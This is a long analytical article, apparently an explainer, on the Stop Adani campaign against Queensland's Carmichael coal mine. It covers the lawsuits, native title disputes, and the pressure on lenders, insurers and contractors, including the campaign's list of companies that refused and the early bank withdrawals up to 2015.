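# The Stop Adani campaign against the lenders, insurers and contractors of the Carmichael coal mine

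## The Carmichael mine and the campaign against it

Carmichael is an open-cut mine in central Queensland, more than 300 km inland, that produces thermal coal for power stations. Its owner, the Adani Group, is an Indian conglomerate chaired by Gautam Adani. The group proposed the mine in 2010 through an Australian subsidiary, Adani Mining (renamed Bravus in November 2020). Stop Adani was the campaign to prevent the mine. Environmental Law Australia, a website of legal case studies, ranks it as the country's biggest environmental campaign since the 1980s fight over a dam on Tasmania's Franklin River. Its members lobbied, marched and went to court, but they also put much of their effort into pressing companies the mine needed, such as banks, insurers and engineering firms. According to *Stop Adani*, a campaign page by Market Forces, a group that works on fossil fuel finance, more than 100 major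 companies publicly ruled out any direct part in the project. The mine still had its first export cargo ready at the end of 2021.

### What Adani proposed

Adani originally planned an open-cut and underground mine producing up to 60 million tonnes of coal a year, with a 189 km railway to transport it, at a cost of A$16.5 billion. That output would have made Carmichael one of the largest coal mines in the world. Adani supplied the figures for the *Carmichael Coal Mine and Rail Project* page of the Queensland Coordinator-General, the state official who manages the assessment of large projects.

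In 2010 Adani said the mine would run for 150 years. It reduced that to 90 years in 2012 and to 60 by 2015, with an expected total of 2.3 billion tonnes of coal. The planned lifetime had therefore fallen by more than half before the Stop Adani Alliance existed, which weakens claims that the campaign shortened it. Planned annual output, however, fell only in 2018, when Adani cut the first stage to 10 million tonnes a year.

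The railway grew before it shrank. In 2013 an Adani subsidiary applied separately for a further line of about 310 km, running north to the coal port of Abbot Point. According to the Queensland Department of State Development's *North Galilee Basin Rail Project* page, it would have cost A$2.2 billion, with room to expand to 100 million tonnes a year. The plan then settled on one new line of 388 km from the mine to the port, and Adani gave the South Korean builder Posco E&C exclusive rights to construct it, as the Free Press Journal's *Adani and Posco to build rail line in Oz* reported. Adani also controlled a terminal at Abbot Point, on the Great Barrier Reef coast, and meant to enlarge it. (The terminal is now the North Queensland Export Terminal, or NQXT.)

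A railway line built for 100 million tonnes a year could carry much more coal than a mine producing 60 million. The Galilee Basin, where Carmichael lies, covers about 247,000 square kilometres and had never had a coal mine, but other companies also wanted to mine there. The Queensland Department of State Development's page *Galilee Coal Project (Northern Export Facility)* records that Waratah Coal's proposal alone came to 40 million tonnes a year. The first railway would make every later mine easier to build. This explains much of the heat on both sides, since supporters and opponents alike saw Carmichael as the start of a new coal region.

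### The arguments on each side

Adani argued that the mine would create jobs, raise public revenue and provide electricity for India. Its Australian chief executive, Jeyakumar Janakaraj, promised to relieve "power poverty" for hundreds of millions of Indians and unemployment in Queensland. Coal Age's *Adani Greenlights Carmichael Project in Australia* reported the company's figure of more than 10,000 direct and indirect jobs. The state government expected the project to bring Queensland about A$3 billion a year in benefits at full capacity, according to Mining Weekly's *A$16bn Carmichael coal mine and rail project approved*, and pointed to 190 conditions it had imposed to protect landholders, wildlife and water.

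The Coordinator-General's page lists 2,475 jobs in construction and 3,920 in operation, but Adani's own economist gave a much lower figure of 1,464 in court. Adani also promised billions in royalties and taxes. Environmental Law Australia reports that by 2025 Adani had paid no company tax in Australia, because its Australian revenue went to repay loans from other Adani companies in low-tax jurisdictions. Company tax is separate from royalties, which a miner pays to the state for the coal it takes.

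Opponents objected to the mine mainly because of its effect on the climate. Mining and burning its 2.3 billion tonnes of coal would release an estimated 4.7 billion tonnes of greenhouse gases, a little over 0.5% of what the world could still emit, as of 2014, while keeping a likely chance of limiting warming to 2°C. Much of the later legal argument was about whether it mattered more that this share was enormous for a single mine or that it was small for the planet.

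Campaigners also had local objections. The mine draws down groundwater near the Doongmabulla Springs, a wetland just outside the lease that is sacred to local Aboriginal people. It removes habitat of the endangered black-throated finch. Warmer seas and dredging for the larger port threatened the Great Barrier Reef.

### The traditional owners

The Wangan and Jagalingou people claim the land under the mine as their traditional country. In 2004 they applied for native title, which is Australian law's recognition of rights that Indigenous people hold under their own laws and customs. A registered claim gives claimants the right to negotiate before the state grants a mining lease, but not to veto it. If talks fail, the developer can ask the National Native Title Tribunal to let the grant go ahead. The Wangan and Jagalingou rejected the land use agreement that Adani offered, and Adani went to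 the Tribunal, which ruled in April 2015 that the mine could proceed.

Adani kept seeking an agreement and won one in 2016 by a vote of 294 to 1, according to Engineering News' *Adani wins native title battle*. Opponents dispute that majority, and several Wangan and Jagalingou people have said that Adani paid them to attend or that nobody counted their votes against the deal. Seven of the people's twelve formal representatives accepted the deal, and the other five challenged it in court. They lost at first instance in 2018 and on appeal in the Federal Court of Australia's *Kemppi v Adani Mining Pty Ltd (No 2)* (2019).

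Australian Lawyers for Human Rights' *Full Federal Court unable to investigate or remedy potential human rights breaches* points out that the judges decided only whether officials had certified and registered the agreement as the Native Title Act requires. One of them, Justice Melissa Perry, held it valid "notwithstanding any deficiencies which might have tainted the validity of the certification". The agreement is therefore lawful, but no court has decided whether the vote amounted to free consent. Adani nevertheless took the result as proof that it faced "a very small minority". Market Forces writes as if the Wangan and Jagalingou were united against the mine, even though seven of their twelve representatives supported the agreement.

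A dispute over the Doongmabulla Springs is still in court. A company of Wangan and Jagalingou cultural custodians, whose most prominent voice is the elder Adrian Burragubba, asked Queensland's environment department to protect the springs from mining. The department took no action, and the custodians sued the state (Adani is not a party). In January 2026 Queensland's Court of Appeal let the case continue. Guenzler (2026) writes in *Doongmabulla Springs case heads to trial after State declines to appeal* that the ruling confirms that courts can enforce Aboriginal cultural rights. But according to the summary in the Queensland Human Rights Commission's *DESI v Nagana Yarrbayn Wangan and Jagalingou Cultural Custodians Ltd* (2026), the judges found it arguable that the department's decision affected such rights, and left the facts for trial. Bravus' *Media statement on Nagana Yarrbayn Wangan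 and Jagalingou Cultural Custodians Ltd* calls the suit "lawfare", denies that the company breached its groundwater conditions and maintains that the springs are not at risk.

### Timeline

The official dates below come from the Coordinator-General and Environmental Law Australia. *Adani Coal Mine in Australia Faces Fresh Wave of Protests* (Williams, 2017) gives the date of the alliance's launch.

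| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 October 2010 | Adani applies to Queensland for the mine and railway |
| 24 July 2014 | The federal environment minister, Greg Hunt, approves the project |
| 4 August 2015 | The Federal Court sets the approval aside, with the consent of all parties |
| 14 October 2015 | Hunt approves the project again |
| 3 April 2016 | Queensland grants the mining lease |
| 22 March 2017 | Thirteen groups launch the Stop Adani Alliance in Canberra |
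| September 2018 | Adani gives up the 388 km railway for a shorter link to existing track |
| June 2019 | Queensland signs off the last environmental plans and construction starts |
| June 2021 | Digging reaches the coal |
| 29 December 2021 | The first export cargo is ready to ship |

Bravus itself counts its exports from 2022.

Adani held its main approvals by April 2016 but did not start building until June 2019. The delay was partly financial, as the mine had a lease but no lender for most of those three years. Plans for the finch and for groundwater were also outstanding until the last weeks before construction.

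### Who was in the campaign

The North Queensland Conservation Council's *NQCC signs up to be part of historic Stop Adani Alliance* lists all thirteen founding members. Nine worked nationally: the Australian Conservation Foundation, GetUp, 350.org, Market Forces, the Sunrise Project, the Bob Brown Foundation, the Australian Marine Conservation Society, the Australian Youth Climate Coalition and Seed, a network of young Indigenous climate campaigners. The other four were groups from the Queensland coast and its hinterland. Together they claimed to represent 1.5 million Australians and said they aimed to stop the mine and "end coal for good".

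The groups seem to have had no formal division of labour, but they did different work. Market Forces focused on finance and insurance. It published lists showing which companies were involved in the project and which were not, and told supporters whom to write to. 350.org Australia mobilised people for protests and public meetings. It ran the touring meetings described in its *#StopAdani Roadshow kicks off to stop Australia’s largest coal mine* (2017), and one of its organisers, Blair Palese, was at Bondi Beach in October 2017 when more than 1,000 people spelled out the slogan on the sand. Cooper reported for Reuters that this was one of 45 protests that day.

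The Australian Conservation Foundation, an old and well-connected body, challenged ministers in court and lobbied politicians privately. Its president, Geoff Cousins, was a prominent businessman who could tell other businessmen that no bank would finance the project. GetUp, a mass-membership campaigning organisation, brought supporters and money, and funded the first successful lawsuit. The local groups had campaigned the longest. The Mackay Conservation Group was the named applicant in that lawsuit, and both the North Queensland Conservation Council and Whitsunday Residents Against Dumping had gone to court over the port.

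Two important groups were not among the thirteen. Adani's opponents among the traditional owners campaigned through the Wangan and Jagalingou Family Council. Galilee Blockade, with Ben Pennings as its spokesperson, used rougher tactics against contractors. Business Standard's *Court bars Carmicheal mine opponent from pursuing Adani's confidential data* reports that evidence filed in court described blockades, incursions into offices and targeted pressure on suppliers.

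The alliance launched with a poll in which 74.8% of Australians wanted Adani to pay for its own infrastructure instead of relying on a public loan of A$1 billion. Respondents could hold that view and still support the mine. Opinion on the mine itself was more evenly divided, with 44% against and 30% in favour in polling by the Australia Institute, a think tank critical of the project. Mining Weekly's *Carmichael to proceed despite renewed outcry from green lobby* quoted the Minerals Council of Australia, an industry group, dismissing the launch as "futile and cynical attention seeking".

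### The lawsuits

Opponents got one full hearing on the mine's merits. A conservation group, Land Services of Coast and Country, objected to the mining lease and the environmental authority, and in 2015 the Land Court of Queensland heard experts on groundwater, finches, climate and economics for five weeks. Adani's own economics witness, Jon Stanford, agreed under questioning that the mine was "an extremely risky project" financially. The court still recommended both approvals, with added conditions on monitoring the finch. The group then asked the state's Supreme Court to overturn the environmental authority, and lost in October 2016.

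The challenges to the federal government's decisions were narrower. They were judicial reviews, a procedure that Environmental Law Australia compares to fighting in a straitjacket. The court can decide only whether the minister followed the steps required by law, not whether the minister was right. If the minister missed a step, the decision goes back to the government, which can take that step and make the same decision again.

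There were four such cases in the Federal Court, and the opponents won three of them:

- The Mackay Conservation Group sued in January 2015. RenewEconomy's *Queensland mega-coal mine approval overturned by Federal Court* identifies GetUp as the funder and the Environmental Defenders Office, a public-interest law practice, as the lawyers. They also argued that the minister should have weighed the emissions from burning the coal in India. But they won, as the Environmental Defenders Office explains, because he had not considered official conservation advice on two reptiles, the yakka skink and the ornamental snake. He considered it and approved the mine again ten weeks later.
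- The Australian Conservation Foundation then took up the climate argument directly, over the effect of the mine's emissions on the Reef. It lost in August 2016 and lost its appeal a year later.
- In December 2018 the foundation challenged a ruling that the mine's water scheme needed no federal assessment. The government conceded in June 2019, when it emerged that officials had not properly considered more than 2,200 public submissions and had lost some of them.
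- A second case about water infrastructure succeeded in May 2021, one month before the diggers reached coal.

None of the three victories left the mine itself without federal approval for longer than those ten weeks. After losing the first round of its climate case, the foundation had to pay 70% of the minister's costs and 40% of Adani's. The judge ordered less than full costs because the case served a public interest. Federal ministers responded to the skink case by complaining of "vigilante litigation" and proposing to restrict such suits, but the change never passed. In November 2016 Queensland changed its water law so that Carmichael's water licence would skip a further round of public objections.

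The port litigation had a more lasting effect. After the North Queensland Conservation Council challenged a permit to dump dredge spoil inside the Reef's marine park, the developer dropped the plan, and a tribunal cancelled the permit by consent in June 2015. This ruled out one harmful way of building the port but did not stop the port itself.

Australian courts have not become much more willing to forbid a mine since then. In 2026 the same Land Court accepted that another Queensland coal mine's emissions would be "a massive amount" but still recommended the mine for approval and left cumulative climate action to policymakers, according to the National Law Review's *Winchester South Mine Recommended for Approval Despite "Wicked Problem of Climate Change"* (2026). The High Court ruled against the extension of a mine in New South Wales that year, but the Otago Daily Times' *Australia's top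 court rules against coal mine in landmark climate case* reports that the fault was planners' failure to consider whether to impose conditions on the project's overseas emissions.

### What a mine needs besides permission

If both levels of government want a mine, a lawsuit over how they approved it can do little more than delay the project. Campaigners could also put pressure on companies, which care what their other customers think, and no law obliges a bank to lend. Campaigners began doing this before the court challenges had failed. French banks ruled out funding the project in April 2015, while the Land Court was still hearing evidence. But each approval that survived a challenge made the companies more important to the campaign.

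Before it can ship any coal, a mine like Carmichael has to obtain:

- Approvals. The main ones were the mining lease and environmental authority from Queensland and an approval under federal environmental law. Water licences and native title come on top.
- Equity, meaning the owner's own money, which is the first to go if the mine fails.
- Debt. Large Australian coal projects usually borrow through at least one of the country's four biggest banks. In project finance the lenders get their money back only from the income of the project itself, so they look hard at that one mine. Adani also sought about A$1 billion for its railway from a federal lender, the Northern Australia Infrastructure Facility (NAIF).
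- Insurance, of several kinds. Market Forces notes that policies usually need renewal every 12 to 24 months.
- Builders: engineers, earthmovers, track layers, suppliers of signals. In Bravus' *Carmichael Rail Network* the company puts the contracts it signed for the mine and railway at more than A$1.5 billion.
- A railway. Coal lying 300 km from the sea is worth very little until trains can reach it, and a mine that does not build its own line to the coast needs access to somebody else's.
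- A port with a berth and spare capacity.

Governments controlled the approvals and kept granting them, while Adani controlled the terminal and could put in its own equity. Most of the other things the mine required had to come from enablers, the companies and public bodies that supply a project with something it needs without owning it. Their leverage over the mine varied considerably. A builder has leverage only until the track is laid, while an insurer has to decide again within two years whether to cover the mine. A lender has much more leverage over an owner that needs loans to pay for the mine than over one that can pay for it with its own money.

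## Choosing which companies to press and counting those that leave

Christian Slattery, who worked on Stop Adani at the Australian Conservation Foundation, said, "We can stop Adani by making sure no one will help build it." Taken literally, this plan would require every company able to do each job to refuse. No campaign has enough people to press them all, so it has to choose, and some companies are much better choices than others.

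### Five tests of a target

Five questions help to tell a useful target from a poor one:

1. Does the project stop without it? A mine cannot ship coal without trains, but it can find another way to feed its workers.
2. How many others could replace it?
3. How much does it earn from the project, compared with what it risks elsewhere?
4. Do its customers, staff or shareholders care?
5. Has it signed yet? Before signing, a company that refuses gives up only a future profit. Afterwards it may have to break a contract.

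The answers to 1 and 2 show how much a refusal would hurt the project. The other three show how likely a refusal is.

A high-street bank such as Westpac does well on most of these. As one of the country's four biggest banks, it had few obvious domestic substitutes. One mining loan is a small part of such a bank's business, and protesters can gather at its branches. Westpac had not agreed to lend, so it broke no contract when it published a policy that excluded Carmichael. The policy followed months of protest, according to Eco-Business' *Financial blow for Adani as Westpac rules out funding Carmichael mine*. Westpac is weakest on the first test, because the mine can go ahead without any bank's approval if the owner can self-fund it, using its own money or borrowing instead of outside loans to the project.

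A specialist insurer such as Apollo Underwriting is harder to embarrass because few members of the public have heard of it. Apollo works in Lloyd's of London, a marketplace where many insurers each take a share of a risk. But the project needs insurance for as long as it operates, unless the owner bears the risk itself, and an insurer that drops one mine keeps the rest of its business. An insurer can also leave at the next renewal without breaking its contract, as Apollo promised to do when its liability policy ended in September 2021. The difficulty for the campaign is that many other insurers could replace one that leaves. In April 2020 Market Forces described the broker Marsh as searching the globe for insurers willing to cover the project.

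MacKellar Group, the Queensland company that digs at Carmichael, is a poor target by nearly every test. Mining Technology reported that it works there under a five-year contract worth A$2 billion. The mine would stop if nobody dug, but MQ World quotes Bravus' chief operating officer as saying that MacKellar won the work in a competitive tender, so other firms presumably wanted it. MacKellar also has a lot to lose by leaving. In August 2025 its Canadian parent, North American Construction Group (2025), announced a five-year contract with a Queensland coal producer and called it the largest in the company's history. It did not name the client, but the size and length match. Bravus says 1,000 MacKellar workers travel to Carmichael, while MacKellar counts about 1,040 full-time employees in Queensland. The two figures may not cover the same people or the same year, but MacKellar clearly depends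 on the mine.

MacKellar's other customers are also unlikely to complain, since several of them run coal mines themselves. Regional firms can even gain from being linked to the mine. In a 2025 press release from Bravus Mining and Resources, the head of Hawkins Group, which was building a workshop at the mine, said his company was "proud" to be involved. A client's press release is unlikely to include doubts, but few city engineering firms would have wanted that quote published. If MacKellar's contract is the one its parent announced, it runs to April 2030, so MacKellar also fails the fifth test.

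### What research on boycotts adds

Academic work on boycotts supports the third and fourth tests, although it suggests that customers matter less than one might expect. *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism* (King, 2008) argued that a boycott threatens a company's reputation as well as its income, and that most of the threat comes through the press. It found that companies gave in more often when the boycott drew heavy coverage, and when they had already suffered attacks on their reputation and falling sales.

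King's data cover 133 boycotts of 177 firms between 1990 and 2005. According to the Kellogg School of Management, a target's share price fell by an average of 0.5% after the announcement, and by 0.7% for each day of national coverage if the boycott lasted. King explains in the Institute for Policy Research's *Do Boycotts Work?* that sales usually changed little. The piece adds that media attention matters more than petition signatures. A bank that expects enough bad press may therefore give in before it has lost many customers.

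King's evidence is limited because it covers only boycotts reported by five national American newspapers, which leaves out campaigns that failed without press attention. Boycotts also usually target a company for its own conduct, whereas Stop Adani asked companies to turn away a client. A company can drop a client more easily than it can change its own conduct, but it can also more easily deny responsibility for what the client does.

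Customers' views can influence a company even when those customers are other businesses. The engineering firm Cardno consulted its clients and employees before giving up future Adani work, according to QMEB's *Engineering firm working on $21B mining project succumbs to climate change activism*. Cardno's chairman said the mine had been controversial with both groups.

King and McDonnell (2015), in *Good Firms, Good Targets*, found that building a socially responsible image made firms more likely to face a boycott, because any lapse stands out. Market Forces' *The Siemens fiasco should scare off Adani's other European supporters* (2020) used this contrast, setting the sustainability claims of VINCI, Vossloh, Sodexo and SAP beside their suspected or known links to the mine. But a company that makes an easy target may still refuse campaigners' demands. All four remain on the list of companies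 that took part or would not rule it out, and so does Siemens, which had signed a contract worth about $30 million to provide rail signals. Siemens looked like a good target on the third and fourth tests, because the contract was worth little to a company of its size and brought significant bad press, but it had already signed and went on to do the work.

Campaigners also face a conflict between getting attention and doing damage. A literature review in *Through the mud or in the boardroom* finds that activists tend to pick large, visible, consumer-facing firms because these draw the media to the cause. This makes sense for recruiting supporters, but a firm's size and visibility don't show whether another firm could do the same job.

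### The arithmetic of replacement

Replacement is the owner's filling of a gap left by a departing company, from another supplier or from its own resources. Suppose that n suppliers could do a job and that each is willing with probability p. Each one then refuses with probability 1 − p, and the chance that all of them refuse is

(1 − p)^n

The last column of this table gives the chance that fewer than three are willing, which matters when one supplier is not enough. The figures are illustrative because nobody has measured p for Carmichael.

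| Suppliers able to do the job (n) | Chance that each is willing (p) | Chance that none is willing | Chance that fewer than three are willing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5% | 8% | 54% |
| 50 | 1% | 61% | 99% |
| 10 | 20% | 11% | 68% |
| 3 | 20% | 51% | 99% |

If a campaign leaves each of 50 possible suppliers with a 5% chance of being willing, the owner still has a 92% chance of finding at least one. With only three suppliers, each with a 20% chance of being willing, the owner's chance falls to 49%. An extra refusal also matters more in the smaller market. Losing one of the three suppliers raises the chance that none is willing from 51% to 64%, while losing one of the 50 raises it only from 7.7% to 8.1%.

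Adani also tried to increase n. In Adani Australia's *Adani Regional Content Strategy (ARCS)* (2017), the company announced an online portal where regional firms could register for work on the mine, railway and port. It presented the portal as a way to spread the benefits locally, but a register of interested suppliers is also useful for replacing a firm that leaves.

If each supplier has its own probability p of accepting the work, the chance that all refuse is the product of their (1 − p) terms. A company that would never have taken the work has p = 0 and contributes a factor of 1, so its public refusal doesn't change the result. Only refusals from companies that might have accepted directly reduce the owner's options.

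The formula assumes that companies decide independently, but banks watch other banks, and one bad summer of bushfires can put off a whole industry. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the project becomes so notorious that none of the 50 suppliers will work with it, and otherwise each is willing with probability 10%. Each supplier's overall chance of being willing is still 5%, but the chance that nobody is willing is now about 50% instead of 8%. This is the best argument for collecting refusals even from companies the mine did not need, because those refusals may change what the rest of an industry regards as normal. Departures can also make the remaining suppliers more willing, because the owner can offer them more money.

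Large loans and insurance policies usually need several willing firms, while an earthmoving contract needs only one. Banks and insurers share large risks to limit their own losses. Mining Monthly's *Fewer insurance companies willing to insure Carmichael* reported Market Forces' statement that several companies at Lloyd's were insuring the project together. The table shows why needing several firms helps campaigners. If each of 50 suppliers has a 5% chance of being willing, the owner fails to find enough 8% of the time when it needs one and 54% of the time when it needs three.

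### How Market Forces built its list

Market Forces' *The Adani List* has two main tables. One names companies that have ruled out working on the project, usually with a quotation. The other names companies that worked on it, financed it or would not rule it out when asked. This gave companies a reason to answer, since those that didn't could be listed in the second table.

The campaign usually began by writing to a company. On 13 February 2020 the Stop Adani Alliance wrote to Rockwell Automation, an American supplier of industrial software and equipment, whose chief executive replied that it was not working on the project and would not do so. Market Forces had published the reply by 17 February in *Rockwell Automation 64th company to rule out Adani* (2020). The post used it to press six competitors that had yet to answer, including Honeywell and ABB, by naming them and giving readers links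 for contacting them.

Other information came from people inside or near the companies. The engineering consultancy Aurecon worked for Adani's port but told students at careers fairs that it had no part in Carmichael, counting only the mine and railway as the project. Market Forces' *Aurecon attempts to spin its way off the Adani List* (2019) attributes this account to students and says staff who raised concerns were told the same thing. Market Forces also used company accounts. Its *Take Action* (2019) cited the annual report of GHD, another engineering firm working for Adani, to show that GHD had a line of credit from HSBC, which was already on the list of companies that had refused.

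The evidence for listing some companies is thin. Of the 43 contractors and suppliers in the table of involved companies, 17 are there because Market Forces "believed" that they had worked on the project, bid for work or were otherwise connected with it. The American insurer AIG covered works at the mine site until September 2019 and in 2022 announced that it would stop insuring new coal mines. Market Forces then received a tip-off linking AIG to the railway's insurance, asked about it, got no clear answer and kept AIG on the list. That decision may be right, but an outsider cannot check a tip-off, and some companies refuse on principle to discuss their clients.

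Pressing a single company could take a lot of effort, as the case of GHD shows. Market Forces' *Adani's engineers GHD stay silent on coal mine work* (2019) complained that the company would neither comment nor meet. That month, according to a later Market Forces account, GHD's chairman had told campaigners to ask Adani. By December campaigners had held more than 150 protests at GHD's offices, and more than 80,000 people had contacted the company. GHD then announced that it had no ongoing contractual obligations on the mine. Market Forces' *GHD's announcement doesn't go far enough* (2019) objected that the company had not ruled out future work. GHD now appears in neither table.

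### What the refusals consist of

A company withdraws when it ends its work for the project, or negotiations to do such work. It refuses when it says publicly that it will not serve the project, whether or not anyone asked it to. The campaign's "over 100 companies" are those that refused, and only a minority of them also withdrew.

The table of refusals has 113 entries, sorted roughly below by the words quoted in each. Another reader would sort several differently, because some fit two rows and a few fit none.

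| What the entry records | Approximate number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| A contract, policy or investment ended | 22 | HDI Global ended its insurance cover in October 2019; Bank of New York Mellon resigned from its Adani transactions in Australia |
| Negotiations ended or an approach declined | 6 | Korea Development Bank stopped reviewing the project; the rail operator Genesee & Wyoming turned it down |
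| A general coal policy that covered Carmichael | 24 | Munich Re, Commerzbank, Westpac |
| A statement with no sign of earlier involvement | 61 | Rockwell Automation, Travelers, Bank of China |

Even the first row mixes different kinds of cases. Several entries are investors that sold bonds in Adani's port. Another investor then holds the bond and Adani keeps the money it raised, although the sale may make its next bond harder to sell. Some contracts also ended for reasons that had little to do with protest. The engineering firm AECOM handed over its railway design and left, and according to news reports in 2018 it was trying to recover almost A$17 million from Adani. AECOM said that what happened next was up to the client, which did not commit it to refusing future work.

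The campaign may have influenced the policies in the third row even if they never mention Carmichael. Westpac limited its lending for new thermal coal mines to basins that already produced coal, which ruled out the Galilee. A few days later, a commentator in The Conversation suggested that the timing might be a response to the campaigns. For a global reinsurer with a rule on all new coal mines, Carmichael was probably one case among many.

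A general policy is in some ways better than a promise about one mine, because it also applies to the next one. But most of the policies on the list apply only to new mines. Carmichael has been exporting coal for years, so an insurer with such a policy could argue that it is now an existing mine and therefore exempt. Allianz closed that gap by extending its rule to existing mines and to renewals.

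### Reading the words of a refusal

Any company that the mine's owner has not yet hired can truthfully say "We have no involvement", and it can still sign a contract later without having lied. If a company promises "We will not be involved" and then signs, its staff, its customers and the press have a clear case of bad faith to point to. An owner looking for a replacement can also see from the promise that this company will be difficult to win over.

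Market Forces generally recognised the difference but applied it unevenly. It kept the Japanese insurer Sompo among the companies that had not ruled out the mine, because Sompo said only that it had no underwriting exposure, meaning it had accepted no share of the project's risk. Yet it counts Canopius as a refuser for saying it was not in negotiations, and South Korea's National Pension Service for answering "none" when asked whether it had ever invested in the project or considered it.

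Market Forces' *Who's out of Galilee coal export projects?* also listed two of Australia's biggest banks on the basis of loosely worded statements. Commonwealth Bank said it was not among the banks that "have been, or will be, asked" to finance the mine, which is a forecast about Adani's behaviour. ANZ's chief executive said he could not see the bank's small exposure to coal mining growing. Market Forces acknowledged that this was "clearly not an unequivocal rejection", but listed ANZ because a journalist had read it as one.

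The scope of a promise matters as much as its tense. A strong one covers the mine, railway and port, and perhaps the contractors. HDI Global said that, to the best of its knowledge, it had excluded Carmichael even from the cover it gave major suppliers. Bank promises were usually narrower. In August 2021 Market Forces accused Deutsche Bank, JP Morgan and Standard Chartered, all on its list of refusers, of breaking their promise by joining a US$1 billion loan to Adani Enterprises, the group company building the mine. A month earlier, a Market Forces post had described the loan as refinancing for the group's airports business. The banks had ruled out only the coal project, not the whole Adani Group, but an owner that pays for a mine itself can use money that airport loans free up.

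### What the total measures

The total grew from over 55 in August 2019 to 64 in February 2020 and later passed 100. This growth shows that large companies saw little risk and some benefit in publicly disowning the mine, but it also partly reflects how many letters the campaign sent. A hundred more letters to firms that Adani had never approached would probably have raised the total again without removing any company from the mine. The total also gives every company equal weight, so Eastern Tree Services, which clears vegetation, counts for as much as Westpac.

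The split by sector is more informative:

| Sector | Ruled out the project | Involved, or would not rule it out |
|---|---|---|
| Finance | 55 | 16 |
| Insurance | 45 | 18 |
| Construction, engineering and other suppliers | 13 | 43 |

Market Forces chose which companies to ask and which to investigate, so these groups are not random samples of their industries. Still, the gap between them is wide and in the direction the five tests predict. Banks and insurers with many other clients would lose little business by giving up one mine. The firms that moved earth, poured concrete and laid track often needed the work, and Adani needed only one of them for each job.

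## Pressing banks, bondholders and the public lender

In 2014 Adani needed A$16.5 billion for a mine and a railway, far more than one bank would risk on a single coal project. For sums this large, banks form a syndicate, a group that lends together on the same terms. Campaigners therefore had many possible lenders around the world to worry about.

### How a syndicate pays for a mine

The owner starts by hiring one or more banks as financial advisers. These advisers model the mine's costs and income, estimate how much debt it could carry and sound out possible lenders. Lead banks then negotiate the terms, commit some of the money and invite other banks to take shares of the rest. If, for illustration, lenders had agreed to cover 60% of the A$16.5 billion and each had lent A$300 million, Adani would have needed 33 of them.

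In project finance the borrower is usually a new company that owns only the mine, so the lenders generally can't claim on the rest of the owner's business. They protect themselves by taking security over the mine's assets and by insisting on a safety margin, which they measure with the debt service cover ratio:

cash left after running costs ÷ interest and repayments due in the same period

At a ratio of 1.5, the mine's cash can fall by a third and still cover its payments. Lenders want to know what coal price, or how long a delay, would use up that margin. At Carmichael they also had to judge whether the approvals would be upheld in court.

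Australia's four biggest banks (Commonwealth Bank, Westpac, National Australia Bank and ANZ) were better placed than anyone to make those judgements because they had lent to many Australian mines and knew the regulators. A foreign bank taking a small share of a loan relies partly on that knowledge. If all four stay out, the foreign bank has to do more of the assessment itself, and its credit committee will ask why the banks that know the country best said no.

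Australian banks' refusal to lend is a weaker signal to foreign banks if protests caused it. A bank in Mumbai has few Australian customers to lose and might see Westpac's refusal as a chance to lend at a good rate. Campaigners therefore needed foreign banks to refuse too, and they won over several before any of Australia's four major banks.

### The foreign banks, 2014–15

Deutsche Bank was a sensible first target because it already had a relationship with Adani. In November 2013 it had joined Commonwealth Bank and Westpac in a A$1.2 billion loan to refinance the existing terminal at Abbot Point. Six other banks, including National Australia Bank and Standard Chartered, left the deal at that time, according to Market Forces' *Deutsche Bank rules out financing Abbot Point coal port expansion* (2014). Campaigners feared that Deutsche Bank would also fund the port's expansion and the mine.

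Market Forces and nine other groups wrote to Deutsche Bank on 9 April 2014. The bank replied a month later that it had adopted a rule against financing projects in or near World Heritage sites unless the government and UNESCO, which oversees such sites, agreed that the work would do no harm. WWF Germany then gathered more than 100,000 signatures in a day, and over a thousand people emailed the bank on the night before its annual general meeting on 22 May. A reef tour operator named Brown was still addressing the shareholders when the co-chief executive, Jürgen Fitschen, ruled out funding the port's expansion, DW reported. His reason, also given in SBS's *Deutsche Bank reluctant to invest in Great Barrier Reef coal port*, was that UNESCO and the Australian government did not agree.

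The bank had therefore applied a general rule to a named project, and the rule concerned the Reef and did not mention coal. Michael Roche, head of the Queensland Resources Council, a mining lobby, called the decision symbolic because the bank seemed to have had no part in the planned expansion. Rowland (2014), in *Deutsche Bank’s Abbot Point decision will not impact the project*, also quotes him as saying that Australia could "readily" meet the bank's condition. Roche was right that the bank could still lend if its condition was met. His claim that the decision was symbolic was less convincing, because the bank had lent on the same port six months earlier and was a plausible lender for its expansion. Deutsche Bank later stopped financing new thermal coal mines under a rule that did not depend on UNESCO.

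Other refusals followed quickly, mostly from banks with less connection to Adani:

- HSBC's chief executive, Stuart Gulliver, had received no proposal. He said in May 2014 that one would appear to breach the bank's commitments under the Equator Principles, a set of environmental and social standards for project lending, as MarineLink's *Banks Won't Fund Coal Port Expansion near Reef* reported.
- Royal Bank of Scotland refused in June 2014, according to Mines and Communities, just before UNESCO's committee was due to discuss the Reef.
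- Barclays said it had "no plans to participate" after receiving 18,361 emails from members of 38 Degrees, a British petition group. The group admitted that the bank could make plans the next day, and asked members to keep tweeting at it.
- Citigroup, Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan Chase gave written commitments on the port, which Rainforest Action Network's *Abbot Point coal export project presents dire threat to climate* (2014) made public on 27 October.

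All of these concerned the port, and only Barclays mentioned the mine and railway. France's three biggest banks, BNP Paribas, Crédit Agricole and Société Générale, went further in April 2015. They wrote to Friends of the Earth France that they would not finance coal mines in the Galilee Basin or the infrastructure for them, as RenewEconomy's *Major French banks rule out Galilee coal investment. Meanwhile, in Australia…* reported. Their promise also covered Adani's neighbours in the basin, but the banks gave up very little by making it. BankTrack, which monitors bank lending, noted that all three remained among the world's top 25 financiers of coal.

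An Adani spokesman replied that the company had not formally asked any of the three banks for money, so their refusal had "no bearing" on it, AFP reported in *India's Adani dismisses banks' Australia coal project snub* (2015). This was a fair description of the immediate effect, but Adani still had to assemble a syndicate of lenders, and by then about ten of the largest banks in Europe and the United States had told campaigners they would not join.

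### The advisers leave in August 2015

Commonwealth Bank and Standard Chartered were different because they were advising Adani on how to finance Carmichael. Advisers often become lenders too, and Market Forces' *Commonwealth pulls out of Carmichael mega-mine* (2015) described Commonwealth Bank as in line to be a leading lender. Both banks left within a week of the news that the Federal Court had set aside the mine's federal approval.

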